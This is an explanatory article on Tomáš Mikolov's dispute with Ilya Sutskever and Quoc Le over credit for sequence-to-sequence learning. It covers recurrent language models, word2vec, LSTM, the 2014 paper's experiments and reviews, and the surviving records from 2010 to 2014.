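# Tomáš Mikolov's dispute with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le over credit for sequence-to-sequence learning and the paragraph vector results

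## The people, the models and the papers of 2012 to 2014

Tomáš Mikolov, a Czech computer scientist, is in dispute with two former colleagues at Google, Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le, over two pieces of work from 2014. One disagreement is over who originated the sequence-to-sequence model (seq2seq), a neural network that reads one sequence, such as a French sentence, and writes another, such as its English translation. Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Le published such a model in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. In December 2023 Mikolov said publicly that he had conceived end-to-end neural translation and discussed it with Le and Sutskever before they wrote that paper. The other disagreement is over whether a published result for the paragraph vector, a method for turning a whole document into one list of numbers, was real. Le and Mikolov presented the method in their joint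 paper, *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, and Mikolov has since questioned whether anyone can reproduce the paper's main result.

In 2024, NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the sequence-to-sequence paper appeared, gave it a Test of Time award, which recognizes papers that have shaped the field over the following decade. The 2023 award went to one of Mikolov's papers on word2vec, his method for learning word vectors. Sutskever was a co-author of that paper.

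### The four researchers

Mikolov began working on neural language models as a student at Brno University of Technology. In an interview that TU Delft published in January 2023, he recalled programming a recurrent network for language during his master's thesis, begun in 2006, and not knowing that anyone had tried it before. At first it did worse than a simpler neural network. As a doctoral student he worked at Johns Hopkins University in 2010, visited Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and interned at Microsoft Research under Geoffrey Zweig. His improvements over older methods were so large that many people doubted them. He said that a linguist at Brno insisted the results must be fake and nearly got him removed from the doctoral programme. He released his code in 2010 so that other researchers could reproduce his results.

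In 2012, Mikolov finished his doctorate and joined Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team. He told the Signal Processing Society (2021) that he developed word2vec and "some of the earliest models for neural machine translation" there. He said this more than two years before the dispute became public in 2023. But it is his own description, and it is loose enough to cover work on bilingual dictionaries as well as a network that produces whole translations.

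In 2014 Mikolov moved to Facebook AI Research, where he wanted to do more fundamental work. He returned to the Czech Republic in 2020 to lead a research group at CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague. In 2025 he co-founded BottleCap AI, which develops AI models that need less computing power. In *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu*, Sedlák names Mikolov and Jaroslav Beck as the people behind the company.

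Sutskever received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 2013, under Geoffrey Hinton. His thesis was on training recurrent neural networks, so he knew Mikolov's kind of model from his own research. He had also helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. He joined Google Brain in 2013 and left at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, which Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes as his startup.

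Le was a founding member of Google Brain in 2011, while still a doctoral student of Andrew Ng at Stanford. His best-known early project there was a network that learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube videos. He is the only person named on both disputed papers. Vinyals finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013 and joined Google that year. He later led work on AlphaStar, a system that plays the game StarCraft II, and helped lead work on Google's Gemini models. Mikolov's claim about early conversations concerns Le and Sutskever, not Vinyals.

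Le and Vinyals now work at Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments. They founded it in August 2026 with Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). Its website lists word2vec and sequence-to-sequence models among the advances that the four founders, between them, "led the creation of". The sequence-to-sequence claim is based on the 2014 paper by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le. The word2vec claim is presumably based on the first word2vec paper, which Dean wrote with Mikolov, the lead author, and two others.

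### Language models and how they write text

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text of *n* words:

$$p(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". Take the sentence "the dog barked loudly", with invented probabilities:

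| Words so far | Next word | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | the | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the | dog | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| the dog | barked | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| the dog barked | loudly | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

If the last word were "purple", with a probability of 0.00001, the product would fall to 0.00000001, making the sentence 30,000 times less likely under the model. The same formula works when the earlier words are a question and the later ones an answer. In *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, a talk at Google that April, Mikolov (2012) gave the example of the probability of "red" after a question about the colour of roses.

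For decades the standard way to get these probabilities was to count. An n-gram model counts how often the last few words occurred in its training text and how often the word in question followed them, then divides the second count by the first. But the words must match exactly. If "the dog barked" never occurred in the training text, seeing "the hound barked" there doesn't raise its estimated probability. The number of possible word combinations also grows exponentially with their length.

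A recurrent neural network avoids the lookup by carrying a summary of the earlier words forward in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after every word. In the version Mikolov presented at Google, the network performs two calculations at each step:

$$s(t) = f\big(U\,w(t) + W\,s(t-1)\big)$$

$$y(t) = g\big(V\,s(t)\big)$$

Here *w(t)* is the current word, written as a vector with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else, and *s(t−1)* is the hidden state from the previous step. The matrices *U*, *W* and *V* hold the weights learned in training. The function *f* maps each number in the new hidden state to a value between 0 and 1, and *g* converts the final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The output, *y(t)*, gives the probability of each word in the vocabulary coming next.

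In the example, the network computes a hidden state from "the", then combines that state with "dog" to produce a new state that reflects both words. From the new state, it computes the 0.1 probability for "barked" and a probability for every other word in its vocabulary. Without the matrix *W*, the earlier state would have no effect, and the prediction would depend only on the previous word. The hidden layer in these models had 50 to 1,000 numbers, and the vocabularies had 10,000 to 200,000 words.

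Mikolov's recurrent neural network language model, or RNNLM, did well on the tests of the day. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave each word, so lower is better. The four-word example has a perplexity of about 7.6. On the Penn Treebank, a small benchmark of English text, a strong n-gram model using five-word sequences scored 141.2, a single recurrent network 124.7 and a combination of several 102.1, according to the talk. In a speech-recognition test on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, a recurrent network cut the share of wrong words from 17.2% to 14.5%.

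The network was hard to train. In training, it compares its prediction with the word that came next, then passes the error backwards through the earlier steps to adjust its weights. The error signal usually shrinks to almost nothing after several steps, so the network has trouble learning connections between distant words. Sometimes the signal instead grows so large that it ruins the weights. Mikolov told TU Delft that about 90% of his models trained successfully on the Penn Treebank but only around 10% did on larger collections, until he capped values at a threshold. This kept the signal from growing too large but didn't stop it from shrinking.

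A program can use a language model to generate text as well as to check the probability of a word in an existing sentence. It draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities. After "the dog", for example, it would draw "barked" one time in ten. It then feeds that word back in as input and repeats, so each new word depends on the ones already drawn.

Mikolov says he had the idea of generating text from neural language models in the summer of 2007 and was the first person to see the results. The 2007 date rests on his recollection, but the slides from his April 2012 talk at Google show that by then a recurrent network could generate passable sentences one word at a time. They include samples from an n-gram model, such as "Piper sweat colonel saying have already made law that would prevent the bacteria", and from a recurrent network, such as "Elaine Mathews is a political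 correspondent for the president's family", which is odd but grammatical.

He had also applied his networks to translation by then. During his 2010 visit to Johns Hopkins, he took an existing Chinese-to-English system that produced hundreds of candidate translations for each sentence, and used a recurrent language model to re-rank them. This raised the BLEU score, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches human ones, from 48.7 to 51.2 on one test and from 33.0 to 34.7 on another. These were useful gains, but the network only scored English sentences that another system had produced. A sequence-to-sequence model generates the translation itself, using the foreign sentence as part of its input. Much of the argument about origins concerns who took the step from re-ranking translations to generating them.

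The last slide of the talk thanks Sutskever, among others, for collaborating on the experiments, so the two men had worked together before either joined Google.

### Word2vec and LSTM

Word2vec learns a vector, a list of numbers, for each word from the words around it. It trains a very small network either to guess a word from its neighbours or to guess the neighbours from the word, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Adding and subtracting these vectors often gives sensible results. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

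Mikolov says he first showed the "queen" result to a sceptical Zweig at Microsoft, before word2vec existed. When he arrived at Google Brain, colleagues were training large language models just to extract word vectors. He thought this wasteful because almost all the computation went into parts of the model unrelated to the vectors. By his account, his simplified method processed hundreds of millions of words in a few hours on a desktop computer, and beat an internal Google model that had trained for weeks on many machines. Reviewers for the first ICLR conference rejected the paper on this method, and it appeared in a workshop instead. NeurIPS (then called NIPS) accepted a follow-up later in 2013. Interest grew rapidly only after Google let him release the code, around August 2013. The paragraph vector extends the same approach from words to documents.

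Long short-term memory (LSTM), which dates from the 1990s, is a recurrent network designed to keep information over longer stretches of text. It has an additional memory, which it updates mainly by addition. It also computes numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, that control how much of the memory to keep, how much to add and how much to pass on. This lets the error signal travel back over many steps without shrinking away, which matters in translation because the first word of a French sentence may affect an English word twenty steps later. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le built their translation model from LSTM.

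### The order of events

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever were working together on translation at Google in 2013, a year before the sequence-to-sequence paper. Their 2013 paper *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* presented a method that learned separate word vectors for two languages and then a mapping from one set to the other, so that a program could find likely translations for words missing from a dictionary. The method translated words and short phrases, not whole sentences.

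Mikolov says he left Google in 2014, and the introduction to the Delft interview gives the same year, but neither gives the month. It is therefore unclear whether he was still there when his colleagues developed their translation model or when their paper on it appeared. It is also unclear whether he and Le still worked at the same company when their paragraph vector paper came out. ML Anthology lists that paper, with Le as first author, under ICML 2014, another machine-learning conference.

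| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Mikolov and colleagues present RNNLM; he releases the code and tests recurrent networks on translation at Johns Hopkins |
| April 2012 | Mikolov gives his talk on neural language models at Google |
| 2012 | Mikolov completes his thesis at Brno and joins Google Brain |
| January 2013 | Mikolov, Kai Chen, Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean post the first word2vec paper |
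| 2013 | Sutskever and Vinyals join Google |
| August 2013 (approximate) | Google approves the release of the word2vec code |
| September 2013 | Mikolov, Le and Sutskever post the bilingual word-vector paper |
| 2014 (month unknown) | Mikolov moves to Facebook, possibly after one or both of the papers below |
| May 2014 | Le and Mikolov post the paragraph vector paper |
| September 2014 | Sutskever, Vinyals and Le post the sequence-to-sequence paper |

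## What Mikolov, Le and others say happened

On 11 December 2023, NeurIPS announced that its Test of Time Award would go to the second word2vec paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues had published ten years earlier. In a Facebook post about the award on 13 December, Mikolov accused Sutskever and Le of leaving him out of the story of neural translation.

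### Mikolov's claims

Mikolov wrote that before he joined Google Brain in 2012, he had the idea of translating by training a "neural language model on pairs of sentences" and having it generate the translation "after seeing the first sentence". He said he mentioned this to Sutskever and Le when they were colleagues at Google, and that they "forgot to mention" him in their paper's acknowledgements. Anyone can check the acknowledgements, but the date of the idea and the content of the conversations are harder to establish because his post gives only his recollection of them.

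The method he described needs little beyond an ordinary language model. A researcher joins each French sentence to its English translation, so that "le chien aboyait" and "the dog barked" become one text with a marker between the two halves. The model learns to predict each next word in many such texts. To translate a new sentence, the researcher feeds in the French words and the marker, then lets the model carry on writing. If the French sentence is *f* and the English words are *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the probability of the translation is:

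$$p(e_1 \ldots e_n \mid f) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(e_t \mid f, e_1 \ldots e_{t-1})$$

This is the usual formula for the probability of a text, with the French sentence placed in front of the English one.

Mikolov had the main components of sequence-to-sequence learning. In TU Delft's January 2023 interview, *Uncovering the Pioneering Journey of Word2Vec and the State of AI Science*, he said that the RNNLM code he released in 2010 included the part that generates text. He may well have thought of feeding it sentence pairs, but the code was public, so anyone who used it could have had the same idea.

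In his post, Mikolov equated his idea with sequence-to-sequence translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used one LSTM, the encoder, to turn the input into a fixed-size vector, and a second LSTM, the decoder, to generate the output from that vector. In a language model trained on sentence pairs, a single network can do both jobs. Its hidden state after the last French word serves as the vector, and it generates the English words from there. The two designs estimate the same probability, so Mikolov's comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the choice of LSTM or the use of separate networks for input and output.

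People had linked Mikolov with translation at Google before 2023. When he returned to Prague in 2020, his new institute, CIIRC CTU, wrote in *Internationally acclaimed expert Tomáš Mikolov coming from Facebook AI to join CIIRC* that he had "helped improve Google Translate". In 2021 he told the Signal Processing Society about his early translation models. These statements make it less likely that he invented a connection with translation after the sequence-to-sequence paper's authors became famous, but neither is specific enough to show that he had proposed training on sentence pairs.

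In the Delft interview, which came out eleven months before the post, Mikolov talked at length about Google Brain, but not about translation, Le or Sutskever. He did complain about credit for other work. He said that researchers had reported language-modelling results incorrectly since about 2014. His best perplexity on the Penn Treebank, around 70, came from a combination of models. After the invention of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, researchers began to compare only single models and ignored his result. He thought this unfair because dropout is in effect a way of combining many models. He also recalled a word2vec reviewer who pressed him to give more space to papers that had come out after his own.

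Mikolov was willing to air grievances in that interview, so it is a little surprising that he left out the one about translation. But the interviewer was asking about word2vec, and people leave things out of interviews for many reasons, so the omission is only weak evidence against him.

He also said in the interview that he had the main idea of word2vec well before he joined Google. For his 2006 master's thesis, he had split a neural language model into two small networks. One learned the word vectors, and the other used the vectors of the preceding words to predict the next word. His first paper at an international conference described this model, so other researchers can compare it with word2vec. There is no known paper from before 2012 in which Mikolov similarly describes translation with sentence pairs.

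### Le's account

Le contested the credit in public. The show notes for *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* (2023), from the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, list a "debate over the Seq2Seq paper credit with Quoc Le" beside Mikolov's reflections on the award, but don't describe Le's arguments.

Le gave a longer account of the work in an interview with Andrew Ng, his former doctoral adviser. The interview is undated, but Le discussed Meena, a chatbot that Google presented in January 2020, and his continuing work at Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in April 2023. The interview therefore seems to predate Mikolov's published accusation, so Le wasn't responding to it.

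Le told Ng that sequence-to-sequence learning began with translating single words. He said that Mikolov's word vectors could solve analogies, and that he and his colleagues wondered whether two languages might share the structure that made this possible. His description of what they did next matches the bilingual method that he, Mikolov and Sutskever published in September 2013. A short list of common words with known translations was enough to line up the Spanish and English vectors. Le said this success made him feel that they should move from words to whole sentences.

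At first they didn't see how. One of their early ideas was to read the input sentence and predict each output word separately, without using the other output words:

$$p(e_1 \ldots e_n \mid f) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(e_t \mid f)$$

Suppose "merci" has two equally good translations, "thank you" and "many thanks". The model gives "thank" and "many" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word, and "you" and "thanks" 0.5 each as the second. If it draws the two words independently, half of its translations will be "thank thanks" or "many you". Le recalled deciding that this approach was too limited, because each word should depend on all the words before it.

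With that change, Le's formula became the same as the one for Mikolov's sentence pairs. A specialist in language models would have started with that formula, because language models predict each word from the earlier ones. This part of Le's story could support either man's claim. If Mikolov had already explained his method to Le, it is odd that Le remembered starting with independent predictions. But if Le's group was stuck on this problem, a conversation with Mikolov, who had been generating text word by word for years, might have helped them solve it. Le remembered seeing the problem himself and didn't mention such a conversation.

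He said that getting from the idea to a working system was very difficult and took about a year. He began with a conventional recurrent network. Sutskever and Vinyals had "very similar ideas", he said, and knew how to train such a model with LSTM. The three met and decided to try it. LSTM gave much better results, but the first translations still looked awful. A few words bore some relation to the input, and most were wrong.

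Le wanted to try other ideas at that point, but he credited Sutskever with arguing for a bigger model and longer training instead. The model's perplexity slowly fell. After a couple of months, the system was getting about five words right where it had previously managed one or two, and they realised the approach was promising. Le thought the project would have taken much longer if they had kept looking for clever new methods.

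The timing fits the papers, since the sequence-to-sequence paper appeared a year after the bilingual one.

Later in the same interview, Le gave another reason for starting the project. Around 2013, he had spent two months trying to write his own version of phrase-based translation, the older statistical method that joins short phrases taken from a learned table. He failed, and out of frustration he decided to train one network to do the whole job. He told this story to encourage beginners by showing that not knowing a field can be an advantage. Both experiences may have pushed him towards sentence translation, but he described the first when Ng asked about the research and the second when Ng asked for career advice. He did not mention Mikolov's alleged suggestion in either answer.

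In the interview, Le freely credited his colleagues. He credited Sutskever with the decision to train a larger model and Mikolov with the word vectors, and said that Vinyals, not he, was the first person at Google to think of using the method for a chatbot. So it seems likely that Le didn't think of Mikolov as a source of the sentence-translation idea, even before a public quarrel gave him a reason to defend himself. But Ng didn't ask him about Mikolov's part in it, and Le could have been sincere but wrong.

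### Socher's reply and the argument about GloVe

Mikolov also complained in his post about GloVe, a method for learning word vectors that Stanford researchers published in 2014. He wrote that they had "copied many tricks" from word2vec. Richard Socher, one of GloVe's three authors, responded on Twitter on 16 December 2023.

Socher congratulated Mikolov and called the award well deserved. He also said that Mikolov was "Schmidhuber-ing a little", though he found it understandable. He was referring to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of LSTM, who has long argued publicly that the field credits other people for work that he and his students did first.

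Socher said he didn't see why Mikolov was complaining about GloVe, since the paper had cited him seven times. He also said the methods differed. Word2vec goes through a text and adjusts its vectors after each example, while GloVe first counts how often words occur near each other across the whole text, then fits the vectors to those counts. Socher thought this was a clever idea in itself and said it made the method easier to scale.

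The seven citations show that the Stanford group didn't hide its debt to Mikolov. He could still be right about the tricks, because an author can cite a paper and also borrow techniques from it. Socher didn't discuss which techniques the two methods shared. The complaint also differs from the one about translation, where Mikolov objected that Le and Sutskever hadn't mentioned him.

Socher argued more generally that many ideas are "in the air", and that several people often have the same one once a subject becomes exciting. As an example, he said that in 2009 he began combining word vectors two at a time, following the grammatical structure of a sentence, and called the result a recursive neural network. A few days later he searched for the name and found that researchers had invented the same thing in the 1980s. Their version had worked with vocabularies of about 32 words and without large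 datasets or modern training methods. Socher cited the earlier work, but said it had hardly influenced him because he had reached the idea on his own.

Mikolov, too, had an idea that someone else had had first. As a student he thought of using recurrent networks to model language, which Jeff Elman had done many years earlier. His case and Socher's make it believable that Le, Sutskever and Vinyals came to sentence translation without Mikolov's help. But Socher didn't know of the older idea when he had his own, whereas Le and Sutskever were working with Mikolov on translation in 2013.

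Socher also argued that people undervalue the work of making an idea succeed at a large scale, and that hardware, data, engineering and teams may matter as much as finding a better design. Le's account supports this for sequence-to-sequence learning, since most of the year he described went into training. Socher didn't comment on what Mikolov had told Le or Sutskever, and he wasn't in a position to know, as he was a doctoral student at Stanford at the time.

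### Where the accounts conflict

Sutskever and Vinyals don't appear to have answered Mikolov's post in public. Sutskever's silence is neither an admission nor a denial, but it matters more than Vinyals's because Mikolov named Sutskever as one of the two people he had talked to.

On 26 November 2024, almost a year after the post, NeurIPS gave the sequence-to-sequence paper its own Test of Time Award. The conference normally chooses one paper, but that year it also honoured *Generative Adversarial Nets*, citing both papers' "undeniable influence" on the whole field (NeurIPS, 2024). The organisers did not rule on who had first suggested the sequence-to-sequence idea.

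Despite their dispute, Mikolov and Le both connect Mikolov with the work that came just before sentence translation. Mikolov recalls conversations, while Le credits Mikolov's word vectors. Their joint paper shows that they were in contact about translation during that period, and it would be strange if they had never talked about going beyond single words.

Mikolov and Le disagree about where the step from words to sentences came from. Mikolov says he already had a method for translating sentences and told Le and Sutskever about it. Le says he moved from words to sentences himself, worked out that each output word must depend on the earlier ones, and found that Sutskever and Vinyals had "very similar ideas". Sutskever's ideas could have come from Mikolov, if the conversations Mikolov describes took place. Vinyals's are harder to explain that way, because Mikolov didn't say he had discussed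 the method with Vinyals, although Vinyals could have heard about it from someone else.

An older account from inside Google also suggests that the idea had several sources. Slides for an invited talk at a translation workshop (Google, 2017) include a short history that begins with "various people" on the Brain and Translate teams trying to improve translation with neural networks. The slides describe the sequence-to-sequence model as based on many earlier attempts to estimate the probability of an output directly from an input, and they don't name an originator. Mikolov could easily have been one of the "various people", and so could others whom neither he nor Le has mentioned.

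Much of what the two men say could therefore be true at once. Mikolov may have thought of training on sentence pairs before 2012 and described it to his colleagues. Le may have paid little attention, come across the same problem later and believed he had solved it alone. Psychologists use the term cryptomnesia for cases where a person remembers an idea but not its source, and takes it for a new one. Mikolov's memory could also be at fault. He may have made only a passing remark about using language models for translation and, after the method became famous, remembered it as a full proposal.

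Mikolov wrote nine years after the paper and more than eleven years after the date he gives for the idea. Le was looking back at least five years. Memories that old can be reliable about large matters, such as who worked on a project and whether it was hard, but they are much less reliable about who said what in an office conversation. The exact words are important here because they determine whether someone proposed a method, such as training a language model on sentence pairs and letting it finish the text, or only expressed the hope, common at the time, of using neural networks for translation.

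How much Mikolov would need to prove also depends on which kind of credit he should have received. Co-authorship normally requires a substantial contribution to the work in the paper, but researchers acknowledge people for much less, including a useful conversation. If he described the method to Le or Sutskever and it influenced them even slightly, he had a fair claim to an acknowledgement. He would have that claim despite the year of work that Le describes, though it wouldn't make him the inventor of the system they built.

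## What the documents show about the origin of sequence-to-sequence learning

There is no known written record of the conversations Mikolov describes, but papers, slides and peer reviews from 2010 to 2014 show how close the published model was to his idea and when each part of it first appeared in writing.

### One sentence pair, two designs

Sutskever and colleagues first described their model in a simple form. An LSTM reads the source sentence, *x*₁ to *x*_T, one word at a time. Its last hidden state is the vector *v*, which has the same length however long the sentence is. A language model then starts from *v* and predicts the translation, *y*₁ to *y*_T′, word by word:

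$$p(y_1 \ldots y_{T'} \mid x_1 \ldots x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1 \ldots y_{t-1})$$

The two lengths, *T* and *T′*, can differ. Each sentence ends with a marker that the model predicts like any other word, and the translation stops when the model produces this marker.

In the design Mikolov describes, a single language model reads an English sentence, such as "the dog barked", followed by a marker that separates the two languages. It then gives each word of the French translation, "le chien aboyait", and the end marker a probability based on everything before it. If those probabilities are 0.5 for "le", 0.6 for "chien", 0.4 for "aboyait" and 0.9 for the end marker, the translation's probability is their product, 0.108.

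The 2014 system multiplies probabilities in the same way, but its encoder reads the English words in reverse order, as "barked", "dog", "the". The encoder has four LSTM layers, each feeding the next. The decoder, another four-layer LSTM with its own weights, starts from the encoder's final state and gives probabilities for "le", "chien", "aboyait" and the end marker. These probabilities would differ from those above because the weights differ, but their product would still be the probability of the French sentence given the English one.

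Sutskever and colleagues listed three changes to their simple model. They used separate networks for the source and the translation, gave them four layers, and reversed the word order of the source. Separate networks added parameters with almost no extra computation, and each extra layer lowered perplexity by nearly 10%. Without these changes, a single LSTM reads the source and continues with the translation, which is the design Mikolov described in 2023, apart from the choice of LSTM. To explain why reversing helped, they even described what happens "when we concatenate a source sentence with a target sentence".

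The training may also have differed. A language model trained on joined English and French sentences normally learns to predict the English words as well as the French ones. Sutskever and colleagues trained theirs only to raise the probability of the French translation. Mikolov's one-sentence description doesn't cover which words his model was trained to predict, and a programmer could easily make Mikolov's version ignore errors on the English half.

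### The idea and the work of making it succeed

The main experiment used English-to-French data from the 2014 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. The training set had 12 million sentence pairs, with 304 million English words and 348 million French ones. Each model had 384 million parameters and represented a sentence with 8,000 numbers. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The program translated using beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and extends them.

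| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One model, source in normal order | 26.17 |
| One model, source reversed | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five models combined, source reversed | 34.81 |
| Baseline's candidate translations, re-ranked with the five models | 36.5 |
| Best system in the 2014 competition | 37.0 |

Elsewhere, "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" reports that reversing the source sentences raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. The starting score in its table is slightly higher.

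The dog sentence shows why word order might matter. In "the dog barked le chien aboyait", each French word comes three places after its English counterpart. In "barked dog the le chien aboyait", the distances are one, three and five. The average is still three, but "the" is now next to "le". Sutskever and colleagues thought such short distances made it easier for training to get started, though they said they had no complete explanation.

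A four-layer LSTM with the source in normal order scored seven points below the phrase-based system. Reversing the source recovered 4.4 points, and combining five models added another 4.2. The paper's main result, that a neural network could beat phrase-based translation on its own, needed these improvements. Reversing the source isn't part of the idea Mikolov described. He already combined models regularly, but this was also common practice in the field.

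Reversing made little difference to re-ranking, raising a single model's score only from 35.61 to 35.85. In re-ranking, the network chooses among translations the older system has already produced, whereas a network that translates on its own has to generate every word from *v*.

The type of network mattered too. Sutskever and colleagues couldn't train an ordinary recurrent network on sentences in normal order. They expected that reversing the order would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, had the same trouble with a similar model and got no meaningful results until they added gates, in a simpler arrangement than LSTM's. Mikolov's networks in 2012 were ordinary recurrent ones, so his idea would probably have failed if he or a colleague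 had tried it with them.

The method's success on long sentences is less clear. Sutskever and colleagues found no loss of quality on sentences under 35 words and only a small loss on the longest ones. Yet Google's 2017 workshop slides listed "Translation breaks down for long sentences!" as a drawback, because the network's internal state had to carry all the information. Google presented attention, which lets the decoder use all of the encoder's states rather than just the last one, as the solution. The 2014 paper made the method competitive on a standard test, but the method was still limited by its fixed-size vector.

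### The reviews of the first version

Sutskever and colleagues disclosed in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers that the network in their first submission had scored only 16.2 BLEU when translating by itself. They had mistakenly trained it on less than a quarter of the available data. After they corrected this, doubled the vocabulary and changed a training setting, a combination of six models scored 30.77.

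That was still below the phrase-based baseline. They also conceded that the model "cannot handle long sentences easily" and suggested splitting long sentences into pieces. They didn't mention reversing the source sentences in the reply, which suggests that they discovered the value of doing so between then and the paper's appearance in September 2014. If so, they had the main idea months before the version that beat phrase-based translation.

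The three anonymous reviewers liked the idea more than the evidence. One called it "interesting and novel" but doubted that it could ever be practical, because a solution had to work for long sentences. Another found the model elegant but the experiments unconvincing, and asked whether an LSTM that never saw the source sentence might improve the re-ranking just as much. This was a good question because Mikolov had already improved translations that way. The third praised the model's "elegance and simplicity".

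None of the three reviews names an earlier work with the same idea. Someone had probably raised the paper by Cho and colleagues, though, because the authors replied that they had been "indeed unaware" of it and that it had come out only a few days before the submission deadline. The reviewers praised the submission's novelty, but this doesn't count against Mikolov, because they could compare the submission only with the published literature and couldn't know what people had said inside Google.

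In their reply to the reviewers, the authors also said that ordinary recurrent networks were hard to get working but that "the LSTM worked on our first try". Le later remembered awful early translations and months of training. Both accounts can be true if "worked" meant that the network began to learn, but the reply makes the engineering sound easier, and it was written much closer to the events.

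### Whom the 2014 paper credits

Sutskever and colleagues cited three works by Mikolov. They cited his 2010 paper on RNNLM when explaining that their decoder "is essentially a recurrent neural network language model" that also depends on the input sentence, and his thesis for the use of such models to re-rank translations. They cited the third work, which he wrote with Razvan Pascanu and Yoshua Bengio, as a source for their method of keeping the error signal from growing too large.

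"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" credits Mikolov with the kind of model its decoder is built from, but not with using it to generate translations. It says Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom were the first to turn a whole input sentence into a vector and then back into a sentence.

The reference list includes neither word2vec nor the bilingual word-vector paper that Sutskever and Le had written with Mikolov a year earlier. Le later told Andrew Ng that this bilingual work led him to work on whole sentences, so the list can't be a complete guide to where their ideas came from.

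"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" thanks eleven people by name in its acknowledgements, including Jeff Dean, Geoffrey Hinton and Kalchbrenner, "and the Google Brain team for useful comments and discussions". Mikolov is right that he isn't named. The thanks to the team could include him, since he belonged to it for at least part of the period, but a reader would have no reason to connect him with the idea.

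"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" thanks people for conversations, the kind of help Mikolov says he gave, but does not name him. His absence would make equal sense if he never described the method to the authors, if they forgot that he had, or if they thought the general thanks were enough.

### What Mikolov wrote between 2010 and 2013

By July 2010, Mikolov had given a talk that included both parts of the idea: generating text with recurrent networks and using them in translation. *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, 2010) shows text that his networks generated after training on newspaper articles, including "silver are for tax-free college details and the university of hawaii". The slides are written evidence that his networks generated text almost two years before his talk at Google. A few slides before the samples, he reported using recurrent networks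 to re-rank Chinese-to-English translations. No slide combines the two, and his list of future work covers faster training, larger datasets and comparisons with bigger n-gram models.

Mikolov came closer in the April 2012 talk at Google, where he suggested that the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, is in principle a language-modelling problem. A good model should assign a high probability to correct responses, given the conversation so far. If the conversation is a French sentence and the response is its English translation, this becomes the method he described in 2023. He made this argument before he joined Google, which makes it more believable that he had thought of translation in the same way.

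Yet later in the talk, Mikolov said that translation was "very similar" to speech recognition for language modelling, and the only translation work he reported was his re-ranking experiments from Johns Hopkins. The slides contain no proposal to generate a translation. The "Le" he thanked alongside Sutskever on the last slide is Hai Son Le, not Quoc Le.

The translation experiments in Mikolov's doctoral thesis, dated May 2012, again use re-ranking. In the conclusion, he wrote that many applications, including translation, could improve "simply by replacing n-gram models with neural nets", a change that would leave the rest of a phrase-based system in place. The translation section and the closing chapters on future research contain no proposal to train a model on sentence pairs.

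He also wrote in the conclusion that "learning information across sentence boundary seems to be difficult", to explain why a program could clear the network's hidden state between sentences without losing much accuracy. A translation model trained on sentence pairs would have to keep that state after reading the source sentence, because everything it knows about the source has to carry over into the translation.

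In his chapter on future research, Mikolov gave an even simpler example of the problem. A person who sees "apple is apple", "ball is ball" and "sun is sun" can easily complete "novel is". He wrote that the usual models, including neural networks, couldn't represent many such patterns efficiently. He had also experimented with genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a network and keep the versions that do best. On toy problems, he used them to get a network to store one bit for 100 steps, which normal training couldn't do.

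These passages make it unlikely that Mikolov had a working sentence translator by May 2012, but in his Facebook post he claims only to have had the idea. The passages may also explain why he didn't pursue it. He understood that his networks had trouble remembering, a problem that Sutskever and colleagues got around two years later by using LSTM. A thesis mostly reports finished work, so not mentioning an untested idea in it is weak evidence that he didn't have one.

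The clearest record of the three men working together is their bilingual word-vector paper from September 2013. To map one language's vectors onto the other's, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, looked for a matrix *W* that would carry the vector of a source word, *x*ᵢ, as close as possible to the vector of its translation, *z*ᵢ:

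$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W x_i - z_i \rVert^2$$

They learned the matrix from the 5,000 most frequent words, using Google Translate as the dictionary, and tested it on the next 1,000. With vectors trained on billions of words of news, the method's top Spanish translation matched the dictionary for 53% of English words, and one of its top five matched for 75%. The method could not put words in order or use the rest of a sentence to select a word's translation.

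The three authors gave Google addresses, and they proposed using the method to improve the dictionaries and phrase tables of existing translation systems. Their collaboration gave Mikolov the opportunity to tell both Le and Sutskever about his idea, but the paper doesn't show whether he did, or who contributed which part of the bilingual method. It includes no plan for whole sentences, but they may still have discussed one, because researchers often keep their next project out of a paper.

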